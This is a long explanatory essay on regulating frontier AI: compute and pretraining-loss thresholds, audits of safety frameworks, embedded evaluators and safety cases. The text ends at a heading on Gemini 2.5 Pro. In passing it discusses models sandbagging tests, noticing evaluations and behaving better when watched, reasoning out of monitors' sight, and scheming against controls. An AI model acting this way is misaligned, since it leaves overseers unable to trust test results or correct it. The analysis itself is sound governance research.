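According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a lower threshold for large developers, 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which he said that an Anthropic-written bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument on 30 November that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. The article gives the approximate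 scale of leading models as 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

That gap looks exaggerated in light of Kaplan's figures, published four days later. If some frontier models used less than 10²⁶ operations, the proposed line is less than a factor of ten below them. Sacks has a better point about cost. Based on Meta's chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 8 million H100-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $16 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford, and the price will fall. He also has reason to be suspicious when a large company asks for rules that its smaller competitors would find harder to follow, although Anthropic's proposal would also bring more of its own models under the law.

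Neither side's threshold would last. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations makes up for about 1.3 years of progress. Exempting companies below a certain size would keep a lower threshold from covering as many small ones, but it would also raise the question of why the law needs to measure models at all.

### Covering companies instead of models

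In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, policy writer Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that regulation should start with the company. They would apply duties to the large businesses that develop the most powerful AI, and identify those businesses by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. Banks and insurers already face rules of this kind, in which supervisors look at the whole firm as well as its individual products.

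A law could cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing AI, whether the money goes to pre-training, reinforcement learning, a teacher model or ten thousand small experiments. Kaplan's disclosure makes this approach more attractive, because he says that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though the total for a single run is less and less informative about the model. A spending rule would count compute that a model-by-model rule misses. Accountants know how to measure spending, and a company can usually tell in advance whether it will exceed the threshold.

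It also suits many of the risks better. A company can be careless with its security, or use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and neither problem is specific to one model. If the duties apply only once a particular model crosses a compute threshold, the company may be free to ignore these problems until then.

A spending threshold could miss a small company with a strong model. Distillation can make training much cheaper, and a company can start from a downloadable model that somebody else paid to train. A threshold high enough to protect start-ups might therefore also exempt the developer of a future model like Kimi K3. Meanwhile, a retailer that spends billions on AI for its warehouses might come under rules written for models that can hack. Lawmakers could reduce both errors by combining the triggers. California already does this to some extent by reserving its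 heavier duties for developers that have crossed the compute threshold and also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A company-based rule identifies who has to manage the risk, but a large developer may have dozens of models in use or in training at once. Somebody still has to decide which of them need a thorough test, and the company's total spending doesn't help with that decision.

### Pretraining loss as a rival number

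A different response is to keep measuring models but use a number closer to ability, such as pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Evaluators give the model text it hasn't trained on and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*). If a model always gives the right token a probability of one in four, its loss is about 1.39. At one in two, the loss is about 0.69. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity by raising *e* to the power of the loss, which gives 4 and 2 in these examples. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

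On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. He also published OpenAI's own record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, describes measurements for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Log-perplexity, another name for the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

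Measuring a model's loss, or its error in predicting text, would appeal to a regulator tired of replacing tests. Nobody has to invent tasks or build a test network, and a computer does the scoring. A cyber range stops being useful once models finish it, but models can nearly always get better at predicting text. Loss also reflects how efficient the training method was, which compute doesn't measure. If two models used the same number of operations and one learned more, its loss will usually be lower.

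But it measures a model before developers have finished with it. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki used OpenAI's own models to make the point, scoring them on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 both report these figures from his article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
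|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Losses from the two companies aren't comparable, since each uses its own text and units. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI models in their public one, which could distort a comparison between the companies but matters much less for a comparison among four OpenAI models.

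Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to indicate the least it can do, but not the most. Low loss is a good reason to examine a model closely, but a regulator who wants to clear a model needs to know the most it can do. High loss is a poor reason to clear it, because reinforcement learning may have greatly increased its abilities since the loss was measured.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a limit that held loss fixed would at most about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they would, especially if the limit led companies to put all their effort into post-training.

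Pachocki had named several of the difficulties himself, including that the measure ignores later training and that companies are hard to compare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, explains one reason for the difficulty in comparing companies. Models split text into tokens differently, and changing the split can change the loss without changing what a model can do. OpenAI also acknowledged that its text sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of its curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Using shared text and a common unit could solve much of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could assemble a suitable dataset fairly easily.

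Cheating is harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it passes any limit. An auditor would spot that trick, but a change in the learning rate near the end of training might look like ordinary engineering. 机器之心 lists such a change among Kaplan's examples of ways to make loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by making it worse. A developer has more to lose by making a model look weak on a broad index of useful abilities, because it has to release a worse product or lie about the results. That protection is weaker for a narrow danger, such as advice on making pathogens, because a developer could hold down the model's score without many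 customers noticing.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pre-training could make models less safe by encouraging companies to train small models and then apply very heavy reinforcement learning. A flaw in one of the rewards could then teach the model bad habits. He cites audit scores for four recent Claude models, where a higher score means more misaligned behaviour. Scores fell steadily from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, built on the smallest pre-trained model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, built on the largest. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well partly for that reason. OpenAI has the opposite fear, that stronger pre-trained models can do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it, and scores for four models from one company can't settle the disagreement.

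Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as one part of an agreement to slow AI development. They see its gaps as reasons to add other measures, and they expect people to notice the worst cheating and improve the standard. They also insist on competent technical auditors, who would read the training code and data and perhaps briefly retrain a model to elicit abilities its developer had hidden. Such elicitation takes the kind of expertise that a regulator might have hoped to do without by choosing a single number.

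### Where the number comes from

The index that Kaplan prefers is itself made up of capability tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses a statistical method from school examinations that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so models that took different tests can be placed on the same scale. Once the best models pass every test, the method can't measure how far ahead they are until someone writes harder ones. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes Anthropic's version as drawing on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and says that its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A regulator who wrote Anthropic's index into law would therefore rely on tests that a developer had chosen.

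A regulator can determine a model's training compute and loss without testing its capabilities, but deciding where to set the threshold is harder. Crossing 10²⁵ operations does not in itself make a model dangerous. That threshold is useful only if models above it tend to have abilities that models below it lack, and the only way to find out is to see what models on both sides can do.

If California's officials were choosing between training-compute thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, they could test the strongest models trained with amounts in between on something like The Last Ones, using a large token budget and a good harness. If several of those models took over the network, a threshold of 10²⁶ would leave dangerous models uncovered. If they all failed, and more tokens didn't help, Sacks would have a stronger case for leaving the threshold unchanged, at least for hacking. Someone would have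 to repeat the tests as training methods improved, and include other dangers.

This is easier than testing every new model before release. A yearly sample might be enough, and a mistake about one model would matter less, because the officials would be looking for a pattern across many. Instead of writing the tests themselves, they could use results from AISI, the public Epoch index or the developers, provided they knew enough to spot a low score caused by a small budget or a poor harness.

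A legislature could avoid even this by using size alone, covering the twenty largest training runs or the ten biggest spenders. That assumes the largest runs or spenders are also the most dangerous. This has been a reasonable guess for most of the past decade, but it is less reasonable given Kaplan's figures, and without tests nobody would know when it had stopped being true.

The officials also have trouble getting evidence, because they most need to know about models just below the threshold, and the developers of those models don't have to report to them. Anthropic volunteered its compute figures less than a month before the California department's first recommendation was due. Developers with more to lose from a lower threshold have less reason to do so.

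## What can auditors learn by checking a developer's process?

Developers set out their promises about testing in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they test for severe risks and what they do about the results. Twelve companies had a framework by May 2025, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, but outsiders and many of a company's own employees often couldn't tell whether the company followed it.

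Homewood, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and his co-authors distinguish two reviews an outside auditor could do. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework. An adequacy review checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. Their guide covers only compliance reviews, which are easier and more like ordinary auditing.

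### Auditing one promise

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "We test for cyber risk before release." An auditor can't do much with that, because a company could keep the promise by asking its model three questions about passwords on the morning of the launch. So the auditor first needs criteria. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each promise into controls, meaning policies, procedures or technical measures whose existence somebody can verify. For the cyber promise, the controls might be these:

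- Every model on the release schedule goes through a named set of cyber tests.
- The tests use the same version of the model that customers will get.
- A named manager signs the results before the release date.
- A score above a set level stops the release until safeguards are in place.

Each question about a developer's process has a yes-or-no answer, but only after someone defines its terms. For example, a company whose own engineers have been using a model for three months may say that it hasn't released the model and so has no duty to test it.

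The auditor could instead grade the whole testing process on a five-level maturity scale. The usual target is level three, where staff have fully defined the process and follow it consistently. The auditor would learn whether testing is likely to continue after the person who runs it leaves, but would learn little about the quality of the test, since a company can run a weak test consistently.

Organisation charts and board minutes show who is responsible for testing. Internal reports, approval emails and request tickets show what the procedure is, and interviews and live walkthroughs show whether staff follow it. System logs, raw test results and the auditor's own experiments provide the most direct evidence about the model. Each kind of evidence in this list gives the auditor more confidence than the one before it, but also exposes more of the company's secrets.

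Auditors do better to start from a company's releases than from its test reports, because the reports lead only to models that the company tested. For each released model, the auditor can note the identifier and look for a test of that exact version dated before the release.

A large developer may make dozens of release decisions a year if minor updates count, so the auditor will probably check a random sample. Say there were 40 decisions and staff skipped the test in 4 of them. An auditor who checks 10 has a 30% chance of picking none of the 4:

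(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

Checking 20 reduces that to about 5%. There are only a handful of major models, so the auditor can check them all. But no sample will reveal a release that the company left off the list.

Interviews help auditors because employees sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers. But employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or would make money from a successful launch.

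Finally, the auditor judges the company compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant, or reports being unable to tell. In the least ambitious review that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads high-level documents and checks the company against its promise as written, so the password quiz would pass. The company then announces that a review took place.

### Was the test run, was it run well, and was it the right test?

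Auditors need hardly any knowledge of AI to check whether a developer ran its tests for each release. An accountant could match test runs to releases in the same way as invoices to deliveries. The check is worth doing because companies in a hurry skip steps, and Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that people do better work when they expect an audit.

An accountant can answer part of the second question too. Suppose a developer reports ten failed attempts on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. The accountant finds in the logs that four of them ended when the connection to the network dropped, and that the scoring software counted these as failures by the model. He can tell that there were really only six attempts without understanding language models. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all of ten attempts, but a 53% chance of failing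 all of six.

But many problems with a test produce no error message. For example, the logs may show that the model abandoned a promising line of attack at step 14. A specialist might suspect that the harness was poor or that the model was deliberately underperforming, while an accountant would notice only that the test had finished.

An auditor without model expertise mostly can't answer the third question. Whether a range with no active defenders is a suitable test depends on who might attack, what they would attack and what models have recently learned to do. A compliance review doesn't cover this. If the framework names The Last Ones and the developer ran it properly, the developer has complied, even if serious attackers no longer do what it tests. Other industries have had this problem with worse consequences. A certifier approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants,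 while the company was filling its implants with industrial silicone.

A compliance review is good at finding where a developer broke its commitments, but poor at finding commitments that were inadequate from the start. Because developers write their own commitments, an audit that penalizes only breaches gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. Homewood and colleagues recommend that frameworks replace optional wording with commitments that take effect under stated conditions. They also recommend that reviewers list every commitment that was too vague to check, which a regulator could use even if it didn't know how to test a model's cyber capabilities.

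### How far to trust an audit

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs the auditing institute AVERI, wants auditors to go much further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, including how it uses models internally, guards against theft and makes decisions about safety. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would probably do some of this auditing.

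The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At this level, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the proposal's near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet do a level 3 or level 4 audit, and Brundage and colleagues want research and trials to make them possible.

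To check the cyber promise, a level 1 auditor might read the developer's test results and try the model through the ordinary customer interface. A level 2 auditor might interview the engineers and read the raw logs. A level 4 auditor would have to establish that the logs were genuine and that the company had no undisclosed model that was more dangerous.

A higher level means more certainty about the facts, but it doesn't make the test any better. An auditor could be completely certain that a developer had run a useless test. Brundage and colleagues address this separately by asking that auditors "define evaluation metrics and criteria" instead of accepting the company's. That would let auditors answer the third question, but private auditors would then be writing the tests instead of regulators, and they would need to keep replacing their tasks just as a public office would.

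They also want audit findings to expire. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when those conditions changed. AI systems can change enough within days or weeks to make a conclusion misleading. For example, if an auditor accepted that a model couldn't take over a company network, a new harness that doubled the model's score would cancel the finding, so someone would have to monitor for new harnesses.

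### New York's hiring audits

Some governments already require audits of algorithms. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it each year for bias by race and sex. They must also post a summary of the results online and notify job applicants.

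The test compares selection rates. If the software selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students visited the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). These figures don't show that most employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. It is covered only if it counts for more than any other factor in a decision or overrides human judgement. The study's title refers to the uncertainty about why an employer had no report.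 The employer might have had no such software, might have decided that a manager's opinion counted for more, or might have done the audit and kept it private.

Almost all the published reports gave impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse figures also had good reason not to publish them, because the maximum fine was $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and evidence of discrimination could cost far more in court. The published audits don't show how much each explanation contributed.

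More reports had appeared by early November 2024, when Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 public ones covering 116 audits. The audits varied because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. It was also unclear whether an audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring decision. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who carry out these audits, describes how they filled the gaps with criteria drawn partly from the law and partly from their own experience.

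Enforcement was also weak. The city agency in charge acted on complaints and had no power to look for violations on its own. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the agency had examined 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

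Frontier AI should be easier to audit in some ways. There are few developers, a compute threshold leaves less room for argument about who is covered, and the audited company makes the product. Most New York employers rented their software, so neither they nor their auditors could usually see how the vendor had trained it. But a developer that interprets "release" or "cyber risk" for itself has the same freedom as an employer that decides how much its software counts. New York couldn't establish who had run its required test, even though the test was simple enough to do in a spreadsheet.

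### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act relies on auditors to check duties that are much harder to measure. Very large online platforms and search engines must assess and reduce the risks they create for society, such as the spread of illegal content. Each year they must pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the audit must provide "a reasonable level of assurance", which in accounting means high confidence but not certainty. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the rule that if the opinion is not simply "positive", the auditor must recommend specific fixes and a timetable.

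The Commission's draft rules for these audits, which *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes, had auditors consider three risks familiar from financial auditing. Inherent risk is the chance that something is wrong in the first place. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors often think of their overall risk as the product:

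audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The formula shows how much an auditor's expertise matters. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a developer's cyber test has a serious flaw, and a 50% chance that its internal reviewers overlook it. If the auditor misses one such flaw in ten, the chance that a flawed test gets through is 2%. If the auditor checks dates and signatures but can't judge a test harness, and so misses nine in ten, the chance is 18%. The two audits could produce identical reports. These figures are invented, and real auditors of AI would have trouble estimating any of the three probabilities in the formula.

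Accounting firms wrote many of the first reports, which came out in late 2024. EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also cites EY reports on other large services. The Act therefore led to a published audit of each major platform it covered, while New York's law mostly didn't lead to published audits. The Commission had opened its own proceedings against TikTok and Meta months earlier, without waiting for the reports.

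Sampling also works better for platforms than it would for frontier models. A platform's auditor can draw 1,000 posts at random and ask lawyers how many are illegal. There is no comparable set of AI-enabled catastrophes to sample, so a frontier developer's auditor has to sample test transcripts, which are only as informative as the test that produced them.

### Accountants, evaluators or licensed regulators

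Homewood and colleagues compared the types of firm that might review a safety framework. These are some of their ratings:

| Type of firm | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Handling of sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Low | Medium |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
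| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. AI evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research study frontier models. The AI audit firms have mostly worked on products built with AI, including the hiring software in New York. According to AI Audits USA, three of these firms produced more than half of the reports published there.

No type of auditor is good at everything, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combinations, such as an accounting firm working with an evaluation firm. The accountants would establish whether the developer ran the test, and the evaluators would judge how well. The danger is that each assumes the other has checked something that neither has. For example, the evaluators might judge the logs without asking whether they are complete, while the accountants confirm that they are complete without noticing that the model performed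 well below its ability.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more radical approach called regulatory markets. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private companies to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy regulation from one of these companies, which would decide whether to write detailed rules, run tests or carry out inspections. The companies would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could revoke a company's licence if its clients caused too much harm. Private regulators could also pay higher salaries than a government can, which might help with the shortage of experts.

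Developers would prefer the most lenient private regulator they could find, so a market of private regulators depends on the government noticing leniency. The government can do this where accidents are common. For example, if self-driving cars under one regulator crash twice as often as those under another, it knows which regulator to investigate. Where disasters are rare, a careless regulator may have the same perfect record as a careful one for years. The government would then have to examine the regulators' methods, including their capability tests, and would need much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

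### Evaluators inside the company

Frontier developers have adopted embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access that is, at best, close to that of staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this approach in September 2026 and compared it with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman promised "employee level" access at OpenAI too.

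Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, a non-profit, employee-like access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the six evaluators can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace and can require redactions of certain sensitive information.

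OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to examine the tests OpenAI uses to find deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's staff get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and it must approve each person on the team. Transluce warns that this access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

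Apollo Research has more time. Its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes a team of six spending four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role sounds more like contract work and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company. He approves of all four choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the arrangement as much more restrictive than promised.

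Even limited access lets these evaluators see more than most auditors have. An accountant reading Transluce's set of transcripts could confirm that OpenAI ran its tests, but Transluce can also look for deception that the tests missed and try some of its own tools on the same models. It therefore has a real chance of answering the second question and part of the third.

Auditors can't always publish what they learn. OpenAI can ask them to remove intellectual property and other confidential information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, but Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can do harm without being released. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer mentions that a test was rushed and OpenAI declines to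 confirm it, Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable. It also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay is reasonable for a security hole, but if the finding is that a test was too weak, the public might not hear about it until after the release.

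METR's first big assessment at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. It opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

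That is far better than silent editing, but readers still have to take METR's word for it. They may have good reason to, although METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. The simplest remedy for a regulator would be to see the full version. Transluce's full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it isn't a public authority.

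### Payment, friendship and the shortage of experts

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to please the client. The Digital Services Act limits this incentive by forbidding fees that depend on the result and by making auditors stop after ten consecutive years with the same platform. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

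The non-profit evaluators have so far avoided the problem by refusing payment. Transluce takes none for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also took no payment for the Anthropic assessment, only free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. But donations then have to cover salaries, and METR's assessment was small. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, on a single question about one company. They held about fifteen interviews.

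An evaluator that refuses fees can still lack independence in other ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before Anthropic announced its terms, the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants.

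The last point is the hardest to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but a developer can end a voluntary arrangement or decline to renew it, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back knows this. A law guaranteeing access could fix that. The social ties would be harder to remove, because people who understand frontier models tend to have worked, studied or lived with others who do. METR is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that the developers consider few organisations qualified. An accounting firm would have fewer ties to a developer's staff, but would also be less likely to notice that a model had performed below its ability.

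### Who judges the auditors

EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, responded to Anthropic's announcement by arguing that an evaluator's expertise and the repeatability of its tests matter as well as its access. (Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.) Repeatable tests let someone else check the auditor's work.

After Enron and other accounting scandals, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

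Much of the body's work would be paperwork, such as checking who paid whom and whether the auditor kept proper records. But to find out whether an auditor can judge a capability test, the body would have to redo some of the auditor's work, as the Comptroller's staff did when they rechecked 32 companies in New York. It could pick an audit that had accepted a low cyber score, get access to the same model, and run the test again with a larger budget and a different harness. If the model then took over the network, the auditor would have to explain why it had accepted the low score.

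A dozen such checks a year would need few inspectors, but those inspectors would have to be skilled, because one who elicited no more from the model than the auditor had would only confirm the auditor's mistake. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period for anyone moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. This would make auditors more independent, but it would also keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing for a while, in a field where one auditor, METR, already covers two of the largest developers.

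## Can developers be required to prove that a model is safe?

A developer can keep every promise in its safety framework and pass a process audit but still release a dangerous model if the promises were too weak. A safety case also requires the developer to explain why keeping those promises makes the model safe enough. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a system is usually assumed to be unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it isn't.

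### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot and needs to show that hackers won't be able to use it for a major attack. The developer starts with a top claim, for example that the release doesn't create an unacceptable risk of such an attack, and divides it into smaller claims that together imply it. The smaller claims might be that a hacker would need expert help with at least one of four tasks, and that the chatbot can't give expert help with any of them.

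Each of the smaller claims needs evidence and an argument connecting that evidence to the claim. For example, ten failed attempts on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, are evidence, but the developer also has to explain why a model that fails there would fail on a real network.

The developer also has to state the context in which the safety case holds. If the case assumes that customers reach the model through the company's website, where software watches for misuse, it no longer applies once anyone can download the model. In an example that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompts and harnesses. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

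Defeaters are reasons why the argument might fail even though the evidence is genuine. For instance, the chatbot may have failed The Last Ones because it ran out of tokens, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. A developer can address a defeater by gathering more evidence or narrowing the claim. If neither works, someone has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

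The same sketch shows how demanding a top claim can be. In it, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Nobody could check that figure by watching the model. As a rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/*n*, so the developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. The developer has to argue from things it can observe, such as failed attempts in a simulation.

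At the same level of confidence, ten failed attempts rule out only success rates above about 26%. Ruling out anything above 1% takes about 300 failures. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. But if the model failed the first ten because its token budget was too small, it will fail all 300 for the same reason.

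### From "it can't" to "it won't"

Buhl and colleagues expected most early safety cases to rely on inability arguments, in which the developer claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried and nobody stopped it. The developer then doesn't have to show what the model or its users would want to do, which is much harder.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) applies safety cases to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. A developer can argue that its model can't scheme, because it doesn't understand its own situation or can't reason well enough. Or the developer can argue that the model couldn't do unacceptable damage even if it schemed. If engineers then caught the model scheming, that would refute the first argument but not necessarily the second.

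Both arguments get weaker as models improve. In March 2026 any developer could have pointed out that no model had completed The Last Ones, but Claude Mythos Preview completed it a month later. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A developer in that position may still be able to argue that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but it needs a different kind of argument for cyberattacks.

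Buhl and colleagues describe three arguments a developer can make that a model is safe. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm but claims that monitoring, restricted access or other safeguards would prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model reliably won't do harm even though it could. In a deference argument, the developer relies on other AI systems that have checked the model.

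Arguments from control, trustworthiness and deference all still require someone to judge test results. Developers can test a control argument by asking a red team to play the attacker and try to break the safeguards. AISI pointed out in 2024 that a red team's failure is good evidence only if the team was skilled and had a reason to succeed. The reviewer also needs to know how capable the model is, since safeguards that contain a weak model may not contain a strong one. Evidence of trustworthiness comes largely from watching how a model behaves, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A deference argument relies on an AI's checks, so the reviewer has to ask the same questions about that AI. None of the three arguments had well-established methods when Buhl and colleagues wrote.

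### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

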